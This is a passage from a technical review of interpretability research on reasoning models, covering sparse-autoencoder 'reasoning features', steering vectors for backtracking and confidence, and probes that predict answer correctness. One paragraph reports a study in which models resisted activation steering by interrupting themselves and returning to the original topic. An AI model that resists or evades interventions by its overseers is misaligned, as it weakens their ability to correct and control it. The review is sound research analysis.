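They define a genuine reasoning feature by three criteria. It must be active on reasoning text and much less active on other text (reasoning specificity). It must stay inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning (non-spurious correlation). And it must stay active when the wording of a piece of reasoning changes but the logic doesn't (semantic invariance).

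To find candidates, they compared 64-token excerpts of reasoning traces with excerpts of ordinary web text and recorded each feature's highest activation in every excerpt. They ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 0.8 means that the averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart. Ma and colleagues tested the top 100 features in each configuration (a choice of model, layer and reasoning dataset). The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations, which makes them fairly weak detectors. In one configuration where Ma and colleagues report AUROC, the candidates ranked by AUROC averaged only 0.667.

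### Inserting words

For each candidate, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into web text. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three words at the front or scattering them through the excerpt. They then computed d between the altered and unaltered excerpts for each method and used the largest of the eight results.

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted words with a d of at least 0.2, a small effect. Across all 22 configurations, which include three more models and two other ranking methods, the range was 43–96%. For the distilled Llama, where Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE, 77% of the candidates from mathematical traces responded, but only 46% did so strongly (a d of 0.8 or more). For general question-answering traces, the figures were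 59% and 25%.

In one configuration examined more closely, putting three words at the front of the excerpt was the most effective method for about 70% of the features. This weakens the case that those features detect reasoning, since words at the start of an excerpt have no earlier reasoning to refer to.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

For each feature that did not respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro read the passages where the feature was most active and guessed what it detected. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. A non-reasoning text succeeded if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase succeeded if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

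One feature was active on a passage that worked out 63 × 400 by multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. It was also active on instructions for packing china that mentioned wrapping the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". Gemini concluded that the feature detects language about handling things one at a time.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way in the main configurations, and none met all three criteria, nor did any they tested in the other configurations. They tested at most 20 features from each configuration, so they did not test another 116 from the main ones that had survived word insertion. Gemini's verdicts were also less confident for the distilled Llama's features from mathematical traces, with high confidence for only 14 of 20.

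In a small steering check using the top three features of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, accuracy sometimes fell sharply, although Ma and colleagues describe the results as "minimal changes or degradations in accuracy". On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%, which is worse than guessing. Steering that strongly may simply have disrupted the model's output. The check is weak evidence about Galichin and colleagues' gains, which came from other features in another model.

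### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the hidden state on reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue that accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. A sparse code z describes h with one number per direction, chosen to minimize

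‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the k directions. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding h, the second penalizes the total size of the numbers in z, and λ sets the balance between them.

The solution moves every coordinate of h toward zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero. The cue therefore keeps a − λ/2 of its size (if a is at least λ/2). For the varied part, the theorem gives an upper limit on what survives:

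expected squared size kept ≤ b² · Ψ(u), where u = λ√(k−1) / (2b) and Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u

The varied part starts with an average squared size of b², so Ψ(u) limits the share of it that the code keeps. Take a = b = λ = 1. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.5 however many dimensions there are, while the varied part does much worse as its dimensions multiply:

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical size of one coordinate | u | Limit on the share kept | Exact share |
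|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

The last column uses an exact formula from the proof. With 64 dimensions, the sparse code keeps a coordinate only if it is at least four times its typical size. The information is still in h, but it is spread across coordinates so small that the code discards nearly all of them.

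The mathematics is sound, but it does not require v₁ to represent a word. If a model represented "abandon this approach" with one stable direction, that direction could be v₁, and the sparse code would keep it just as easily. The theorem shows that sparse codes favour whatever stays the same across examples. Whether that is a word or a strategy is an empirical question, and Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

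### Are the criteria too strict?

A determined search will find mistakes even in a good detector. Gemini could write five texts of each type per round for up to ten rounds, and the search ended once it had three successes of each type. A detector that wrongly responded to 10% of the non-reasoning texts would have about an 89% chance of producing at least three false alarms in 50 texts.

But three-quarters of the searches that Ma and colleagues counted were much shorter, ending within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each type. The same 10% detector would reach three false alarms within ten tries only about 7% of the time. So most of these features failed by a wide margin and would have failed under somewhat looser criteria too.

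What counts as reasoning is more debatable. Some of the supposedly non-reasoning texts describe a person working out which car tire looks low or which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. Solving these practical problems is arguably reasoning, and a feature for planning should respond to these texts. The texts about tourists on a jungle path are better counterexamples.

The paraphrases have a more serious problem, because some of them change the reasoning. In one original passage, the model divides 17 candies by 2, gets 8.5, notices that it can't give away half a candy, and turns to whole numbers. The paraphrase goes straight to whole-number division and gets 8 with 1 left over. The answer is unchanged, but the rejected 8.5 has disappeared, and that was the one bit of backtracking in the passage. A true backtracking feature *should* go silent here. (This particular feature was also active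 on the car tires, so it isn't a backtracking feature anyway.)

A feature can also fail to activate because the SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines SAEs of this kind. In its examples from GPT-2, paraphrasing a sentence kept its recognizable content but removed a rare feature from the active set. The SAE for the distilled Llama has no such limit, so this can't explain the failures there.

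Ma and colleagues selected features that separate reasoning from web text, but researchers are most interested in specific behaviors such as backtracking, which a feature would have to separate from other reasoning. The 64-token excerpts will also often be too short to include both an approach and the decision to abandon it. The results are therefore strong evidence against claims that a feature detects reasoning in general, but weaker evidence about features for backtracking or verification.

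### Single features and dense directions

Ma and colleagues did not test dense directions, such as those from a difference of means or a linear probe, which can use thousands of numbers in a hidden state at once with no penalty. Their results therefore don't show whether the critique applies to such directions. They do cite Venhoff and colleagues' difference-of-means vectors alongside SAE work, and they say that reasoning could be spread over many features.

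In their mathematical model, however, a difference of means would do no better. The varied part g averages to zero over many pieces of reasoning, so averaging h removes g as thoroughly as sparsity does and leaves only a·v₁, the cue. A dense direction can represent a strategy only if the strategy has a consistent effect on the hidden states apart from the effect of the words.

That may well happen. Jeong and colleagues' probes still identified simple operations when a span contained words typical of a different operation. But Jeong and colleagues measured how well a probe ranks examples on average, while Ma and colleagues searched for texts that would make a feature fail. Applying the insertion and paraphrase tests to a dense backtracking vector would be a fairly small experiment and would allow a direct comparison.

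### Replies and later work

The published version of Galichin and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2026 and doesn't mention the critique, probably because its text was already final. Ma and colleagues didn't directly test the 46 features; they used the same SAE but chose their candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Features selected for being active near ten particular words seem unlikely to do better than those candidates when someone inserts those words, but this is a guess. Other researchers still accept the original claim without question. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms".

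Lin and colleagues built on the critique with a measure that needs no paraphrases. They calculate how much each earlier token influences a feature's activation, turn these influences into shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of the shares. The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. Features with higher entropy tended to be harder to trigger with inserted words (a rank correlation of −0.46). When a context-dependent feature was compared with a word-driven one, the context-dependent feature had higher entropy 73–84% of the time. High entropy still doesn't prove that a feature detects reasoning, since a feature for formal mathematical prose would also draw on many tokens.

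Another response is to give the SAE more text at once. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B-Base on ordinary text, averaged its hidden states over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, and trained an SAE on the averages. In passages without the usual cue words, this SAE detected 66% of the backtracking, while two SAEs that encode one token at a time detected less than 5%.

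This is probably the best evidence so far that Ma and colleagues' result partly reflects the type of SAE they tested. Making a plan and then abandoning it takes many tokens, so a feature that describes a single token may not capture it. However, the 66% doesn't account for false alarms, and passages about backtracking contain other distinctive words even without "wait". A text-only baseline on the same passages would show how much those words help.

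Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an SAE on whole reasoning steps, giving it the earlier steps as context so that its features describe only what is new in each step. They built versions from two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. A classifier using features from the Llama version was 80.6% accurate at judging whether steps were correct on grade-school problems, compared with 74.4% for the better token-level SAE. On MATH-500, the token-level SAE did slightly better, with 86.9% accuracy to the step-level SAE's 86.2%.

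The step features were best at predicting the first word of the step, with a perplexity as low as 1.5, meaning that the classifier was about as uncertain as if it had one or two equally likely words to choose from. A feature that mostly records whether a step starts with "Wait" or "So" could look like a reasoning feature for the reasons Ma and colleagues describe. Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model contains some information about whether a step is correct before writing it, but their encoder reads the finished step, so the result can't establish this.

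### What a failed test rules out

If a supposed backtracking feature is active on "Please wait by the entrance", its activity alone isn't evidence that a model is backtracking. A few good counterexamples are enough to show this, which is useful to anyone building a monitor. If a feature passes the test, the result is less conclusive, because a better search might still find a counterexample. Even if every feature in an SAE failed, the model could represent backtracking in a form that the SAE doesn't capture.

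Insertion and paraphrase tests also examine only what activates a feature, not how the model uses it. A word detector could be part of a strategy. A model's own trace is part of its input, so it might write "Wait", detect the word, and then recheck its last step. The detector would fail Ma and colleagues' second criterion even though the rechecking depended on it.

Changing the words alone can have large effects. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports steering a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model at its last layer, where a vector can affect only the choice of the next token. On problems from AIME 2025, the number of backtracking steps fell from 35.5 to 5.9.

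Researchers could test whether a feature that detects a word also helps the model catch errors. They would plant errors, leave "Wait, let me check" in the trace, and erase the feature. If the model then catches fewer errors than it does when they erase a random feature, the word detector is helping it check, even though it responds to a word.

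## Steering experiments on backtracking and uncertainty

Steering experiments test whether changing a model's hidden states changes its behavior, which a probe's score or a sparse feature's activity can't show. Three studies have steered backtracking with directions derived from different sources. Venhoff and colleagues derived theirs from sentences labelled as backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used the text just before such sentences. Cheng and colleagues used a question about the model's confidence.

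### Vectors from labelled sentences

Venhoff and colleagues first compared 100 traces from R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o to find behaviors typical of reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from probability to lateral thinking. Distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced traces of up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviors in them using six labels. The researchers steered with vectors for four of these: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge. They left out deduction and restating the task because ordinary models do these about as much as reasoning models do.

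Every layer gives a different vector, so they had to choose one. For each layer, they estimated how much the model's next-token probabilities would change if they added the vector u just before a labelled passage. They used a gradient, which describes how quickly the change L grows as each number in the hidden state h moves:

estimated effect = u · ∂L/∂h

If u is (2, 0) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5), the estimated effect is 0.6. For backtracking, the researchers chose layer 12 in the Llama model, layer 17 in the smaller Qwen model and layer 29 in the larger one. The Llama model's first layers also had large effects, but they ignored these layers because the vectors there closely resembled the model's input vectors for particular tokens.

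That precaution is sensible, but the method can still favour a vector that mainly changes the probability of "Wait", because it measures the effect on the next token at a place where that token is often "Wait". The researchers also averaged the absolute size of the effect, so a layer could score highly even if its vector made backtracking less likely.

The researchers scaled each vector to the length of the average hidden state, then added or subtracted it while the models worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased the fraction of the trace that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that fraction. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing had the same effect on the behaviors they correspond to.

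GPT-4o both labeled the data used to build the vectors and scored the results, so a vector that affects only phrasing could pass this test. Accuracy would have been a useful second measure, though the 1,000-token limit probably cut off many traces before the final answer.

The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty pointed in moderately similar directions. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that models often express uncertainty before they change approach, but they conclude from the steering results that the two behaviors have different mechanisms. Supporting that conclusion would require knowing how much each vector changes the other behavior. If the backtracking vector raised uncertainty as much as it raised backtracking, GPT-4o might be giving two labels to one effect.

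### A direction from the sentence before

Ward and colleagues used the same kind of labels on 300 traces from the distilled Llama model, but they computed the difference of means at various distances before the backtracking began. At layer 10, the most effective vector came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. It worked better than a vector from the position where the backtracking starts.

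At that distance, the vector is less likely to reflect that the model is about to write "Wait", because the next word is an ordinary word of the previous sentence and the hidden state doesn't yet have to make "Wait" likely. However, the vector could reflect the type of sentence that tends to come before "Wait", such as a tentative conclusion. Steering might then work by making the model write more tentative conclusions, which it goes on to question.

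The researchers also ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces and computed a vector from its hidden states. Adding this vector to the distilled model induced backtracking about as well as adding the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that the distilled model has learned to use for backtracking. Venhoff and others take up this idea in a 2026 paper.

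The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This isn't very surprising, since the distilled model started as a copy of the base model and both were reading the same text. The models' different responses to the vectors are more interesting. But Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered its approach in other words would have scored zero.

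### The logit-lens test

The simplest explanation for the vector's effect is that it directly raises the score of the word "wait". The logit lens tests this by treating a vector from the middle of the model as if it were a final hidden state. The model's unembedding matrix, W, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and converts the final hidden state into token scores. Ward and colleagues multiplied each steering vector v by this matrix and averaged the scores of all tokens that contain "wait" or "but":

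s(v) = average of (Wv) over those tokens

Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers and that the matrix has the rows (2, 0, 0) for "wait", (1, 1, 0) for "but" and (0, 2, 0) for "so". Two directions then give very different results:

| Direction | "wait" | "but" | "so" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B = (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direction A promotes the backtracking words directly, while B has no direct effect on any word. The base model's layer-10 vector resembled B. Vectors from later layers were more like A but less effective for steering.

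B can still lead to "wait" indirectly. If a later layer adds the third number of the hidden state to the first, B becomes (1, 0, 1), and "wait" gets a score of 2. If the distilled model has such a layer and the base model doesn't, adding B will make only the distilled model write "wait", as Ward and colleagues observed with their vector.

The real model has more than 20 layers above layer 10, and any of them could do something similar. The logit lens therefore rules out only the direct route. It can't distinguish a vector that means "this approach is failing" from one that means "write 'Wait' in a moment".

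### Random noise and a failed probe

Ward and colleagues compared their vector with several others, including the average hidden state, vectors for deduction and for restating the problem, and random noise. Their vector increased the use of "wait" far more than any of these, but random noise also increased it, and the text stayed coherent. In a post about the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the noise effect as slight and leave its explanation to future research.

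The model may be reacting to the disturbance. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that they sometimes interrupted themselves with phrases such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic, even though the steering continued. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases. If noise pushes a reasoning model into a small mistake, "Wait" may be a sensible response to what it has just written. Neither study tests this explanation for the noise result, but the possibility is a good reason to include random vectors as a control in any steering experiment on backtracking.

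The vector detected backtracking poorly. When Ward and colleagues projected the distilled model's ordinary hidden states onto it, they found the direction present throughout the trace, sometimes with no backtracking afterward. The model also sometimes backtracked without it. This evidence comes from case studies without an AUROC, so it's unclear how weak the detector is. The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They also tested whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

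### A direction from stated confidence

Cheng and colleagues studied uncertainty more directly, by asking the model how confident it was. They used three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a Qwen model distilled from R1. The traces came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A language-model judge marked the answer proposals, the sentences where the model gives an answer and could plausibly stop. About 89% of the judge's selections matched the researchers' labels.

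In 84–89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed it about five to nine times on average. Most of what the study calls backtracking after an answer is therefore closer to verification or repetition.

After each proposal, the researchers inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 6 and 8 equal probability, for example, its stated confidence would be 7. They split the proposals at the median confidence and took 100 from each half. The confidence direction is the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the last token of the inserted words.

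For comparison, they used a commitment direction, the difference between a trace's final proposals and its earlier ones. They added or subtracted each direction at a single token, then measured the model's stated confidence and the probability that the next token was one of seven backtracking words, including "Wait", "But" and "Maybe".

In Olmo 3, subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability of a backtracking word by 0.361, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.224, for a total range of 0.585. The table gives this range for each model and direction.

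| Model | Backtracking word, confidence direction | Backtracking word, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| Distilled Qwen | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking words about as well as the commitment direction, which was made for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. These figures are probably a little high because they are for the best of five directions of each type, chosen by their results on the test proposals. Both types were selected this way, so the selection doesn't explain the asymmetry.

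The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the layers the researchers compared, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. Dissimilar directions can still have the same effect if later layers turn both into a change in the same words. The similarity may also be low partly because one direction comes from the end of a proposal and the other from the end of a question about confidence. Venhoff and colleagues took both their uncertainty and backtracking vectors from passages that GPT-4o had labelled. Many of those passages probably contain words like "wait" and "hmm", which may be why the two vectors were more alike.

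Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the direction merely represents position in the trace or the probability of a backtracking word. They tested position because high confidence is more common late in a trace. When they matched the groups by position, the direction kept about 89% of its effect on backtracking words. A direction built from the probability of a backtracking word controlled those words even better, but it had little effect on stated confidence.

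### Longer traces and changed answers

The probability of one word is a narrow measure, so Cheng and colleagues also kept steering while the model continued from a proposal. Adding the confidence direction after proposals in the middle of a trace shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of answer proposals by about 4.2. Subtracting it lengthened the response by 2,511 tokens and added about 4.8 proposals.

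Accuracy barely changed at the steering strengths they used, but they chose those strengths partly to keep accuracy stable. When they subtracted twice as much of the direction in Qwen3, accuracy fell by 41 points. They also tried weak positive steering from the start of the trace, which shortened responses by 8–20% and reduced average accuracy by 0.4–2.3 points. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared when they started steering after the model had written 5,000 tokens.

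If the confidence direction really controls a checking strategy, lowering confidence should help the model catch errors. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on problems where the model had found the right answer in the same trace or another one. They also looked at correct proposals on problems where it had ended with a wrong answer in some trace. Adding up their figures for the three models gives:

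| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended correctly | Correct proposals that ended wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 of 744 | 58 of 652 |
| Lower confidence | 136 of 744 | 73 of 652 |
| Higher confidence | 97 of 744 | 45 of 652 |

Lowering confidence corrected 15 more wrong answers but also made 15 more correct answers wrong. These differences are small, and each proposal contributed four continuations, so chance could explain much of the differences. There is little sign that the steered models became better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. They seem to have become slightly more likely to change their answer in either direction.

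### When success means writing "wait"

Scoring steering by counting words such as "wait" can reintroduce a lexical confound, even when the steering direction doesn't come from backtracking text. Counting more phrases doesn't necessarily help. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) used many phrases to count reversals in traces, but "wait" made up 87% of the matches. The study describes its count as a surface measure and uses it only to compare conditions.

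Steering can change how a model uses the word "wait", so even comparing keyword counts with and without steering is risky. Ward and colleagues checked their keyword count against GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences with "wait" as backtracking. At the strongest steering setting they tested, it labeled only 48% as backtracking.

Their figures allow a rough correction. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled about 98 sentences as backtracking for every 100 sentences with "wait", counting those it found without the keyword. With the strongest steering, it labelled about 76. If steering doubled the number of sentences with "wait", backtracking as labelled by GPT-4o would therefore rise by only about 55%. The word count thus exaggerates the increase in backtracking but does not account for all of it. GPT-4o may also have been too strict, since Ward and colleagues read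 the keyword sentences and judged about 83% of them to be real backtracking.

Cheng and colleagues provide a clearer case in which the model's use of a backtracking word doesn't match whether it continues reasoning. They took proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and either steered the last token or inserted a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X". They measured whether the model stopped reasoning within 128 tokens. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

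| Model | Backtracking word, steering | Stopped reasoning, steering | Backtracking word, inserted sentence | Stopped reasoning, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −48 | +11 | −3 | +16 |
| Qwen3 | −70 | +16 | −14 | +27 |
| Distilled Qwen | −71 | +26 | −31 | +44 |

Steering was much more effective than the inserted sentence at removing the backtracking word, but less effective at ending the reasoning. In many cases, the steered model must have kept reasoning without writing "Wait". Measuring only the next word would therefore have greatly overestimated steering's effect on whether the model stopped reasoning.

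Several results don't depend on counting such words, including the changes in response length, stated confidence and final answers in Cheng and colleagues' study. The number of answer proposals in that study is also mostly independent of these counts, although a language model identified the proposals. The labels used by Venhoff and colleagues are only partly independent, because GPT-4o can use "Wait" as a cue. In Ward and colleagues' study, the similarity between the base and distilled vectors doesn't depend on the count, but the choice of the best position and layer does, as does the finding that the base model never backtracks. Researchers who steer models toward or away from tool calls can measure the effect more easily, by checking whether a call occurred.

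Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, offer another partial solution. They built a direction for Qwen3-8B from a game in which the model must guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash. To get the direction, they subtracted the hidden states before the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule from those after it. The direction should therefore represent something like being on the right track, and building it doesn't require labelled backtracking.

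Steering toward low values on this axis made backtracking phrases more common on competition mathematics, and steering toward high values made them rarer. This result again relies on a list of phrases. Steering also changed the solutions to 225 programming problems, where the measures did not depend on counting words like "wait". High values led to fewer lines of code, comments and type hints, while low values led to longer solutions with rambling comments. This is still indirect evidence about checking, because a model can write fewer comments for reasons other than confidence.

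### Steering without detecting

Ward and colleagues' direction could be used to cause backtracking but not to detect it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The second depends only on the length of the sentence and varies evenly between 0 and 10. The first equals the second, plus 1 if the current approach is failing.

The difference of means between failing and other approaches is u = (1, 0). Its AUROC as a detector is about 0.6, because it depends only on the first number, which mostly reflects sentence length. It still works perfectly as a steering vector, because adding it to (4, 4) gives (5, 4), exactly the state the model would have with the same sentence length and a failing approach.

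The best detector is (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and gets 1 for a failing approach and 0 otherwise. In general, when both classes vary in the same roughly bell-shaped way around their averages, the best linear detector is

w = Σ⁻¹u

where Σ is the covariance within each class, a table of how the numbers vary together among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on variation that has nothing to do with the label. This is useful for detection, but the resulting direction may no longer be the one along which the two classes differ. Adding (1, −1) to (4, 4) gives (5, 3), which never occurs in the invented model because the two numbers can't differ by 2.

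Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with directions for truthfulness and sentiment. They tried a range of directions between u and a version of w, and adjusted the steering strength so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for detection. They didn't test backtracking, but their reasoning should apply to any direction computed this way.

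In Cheng and colleagues' study, steering along the confidence direction strongly changed the probability of backtracking words in the distilled Qwen model. But the projection of that model's unsteered hidden states onto the direction had no correlation (0.00) with whether it committed to its answer, compared with correlations of 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3. The projection did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46), so in the distilled model it tracked the next word better than the decision to stop.

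A direction can also influence a model strongly while hardly varying in normal use. If its strength is always between 2 and 3, an observer learns little from it, but raising it to 10 may still affect later layers. This could be what happens with Ward and colleagues' direction, which is present nearly everywhere and has little effect unless the steering is at least moderately strong.

Studies outside reasoning traces have also found that what a probe can decode from hidden states can differ from what affects the model's behavior. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing the hidden states at certain positions in the middle layers changed the models' answers, although probes could recover little about the count from those positions. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that only a probe relied on changed the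 probe's output but not the model's behavior.

### What a steered model reveals about an ordinary one

Successful steering shows that changing the hidden states is enough to change the output. It doesn't show that the model makes the same change when it backtracks without steering, a limit that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also found traces in which a model stopped reasoning with a phrase about how much time it had spent, then committed to an answer without expressing much confidence. Confidence may therefore be only one of the things that stop a model from rechecking.

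*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves more generally that steering almost certainly moves a model into states that no prompt could produce exactly. The theorem only rules out an exact match, so a steered state could still be extremely close to a natural one. How far the steered state is from anything the model normally produces matters more in practice, so a vector as long as the average hidden state, like those of Venhoff and colleagues, is more worrying than a small one.

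Subtracting a vector isn't the same as removing a signal, either. Let û be a direction scaled to length 1. Subtraction and removal are then

subtraction: h′ = h − αû

removal: h′ = h − (h · û)û

If the hidden state has a component of 2 along û, subtracting 10 changes it to −8, while removing the component changes it to 0. Backtracking might decrease at −8 because the model is in an unusual state or because the vector now suppresses "Wait". A decrease at 0 is better evidence that the model was using that component, provided that removing random directions doesn't have the same effect.

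The three main studies all measure behavior after adding or subtracting a vector. McKenzie and colleagues came closer to a removal test in their study of models that resist steering. When they set 26 SAE features to zero, the models' rate of repeated attempts at an answer fell by 25%. Controls with random features suggested that the effect was specific to those 26.

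## Predicting answers and errors before they are written

Most of the steering experiments concern what a model writes within the next few words. Other probes predict outcomes much further ahead in the trace, such as whether the answer will be correct or which step will make the attempt fail. If these predictions work, hidden states could reveal an error before the model writes it. But some probes succeed by detecting that a problem is hard, since hard problems usually lead to wrong answers whatever happens in the reasoning.

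### Probes for correct answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, question it and keep reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states indicate if such an intermediate answer is correct. Later work on correctness probes in reasoning models builds on their study.

The researchers used five distilled models and the RL-trained QwQ-32B on problems in mathematics and logic. They cut each reasoning trace into chunks at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "verify". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the known solution. A small probe took the last-layer hidden state at the end of the chunk and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

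AUROC was usually above 0.7. It was above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, but that figure comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.80 on competition mathematics but only 0.56 on logic.

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop reasoning early. When they stopped the distilled Llama model at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, it used 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently. However, a probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would also save tokens, because it would stop the model early on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones.

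In another test, the probe predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model reached it. Its accuracy was 79% at best and about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the answers in that dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about as well as the probe at its best. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, also rose as the model got closer to the answer.

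### Easy problems and good reasoning

A probe can predict correctness well from problem difficulty alone. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard problem ten times and gets one right. A probe gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. There are 100 ways to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same problem. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though it has no information about how any attempt is going.

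Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of success:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUROC within problems is 0.5, and the AUROC between problems is 81/82. If a study has only one trace per problem, λ is zero, and a high AUROC alone can't show that the probe detects anything about the attempt.

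Problem difficulty also strongly predicts correctness on real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 R1 traces was correct without using the trace, relying only on the model's other attempts at the same problem, of which there was usually one. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, within the range reported in studies of hidden-state probes.

Bulut then rebuilt a probe from David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that predicts success after only four tokens of the trace. On traces from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the rebuilt probe scored 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough successful and failed attempts, it scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing, and it did no better at nine later points up to token 512. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem averaged at most 0.556. Three of the 22 problems showed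 stronger signals, but in two of those the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to answer without much reasoning.

These results leave open whether Zhang and colleagues' findings hold, because their probe mostly examined answers already in the text, and one trace could contain both right and wrong answers. Bulut predicts that adding a question-only baseline and comparing answers within each problem would substantially lower their figures, but hasn't tested this.

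There is some evidence that probes can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem before the answer is stated. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of traces on logic questions, keeping only traces that had not yet stated an answer. In a test with 73 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. On a second set of questions, a language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens did about as well, so the text also contains much of this signal.

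The same study shows that the input to a supposed forecast can easily contain the answer. Its older test cut each trace at the line for the final answer, but an audit found that the correct conclusion already appeared before that line in 56% of the answers.

### Error signals at the first step

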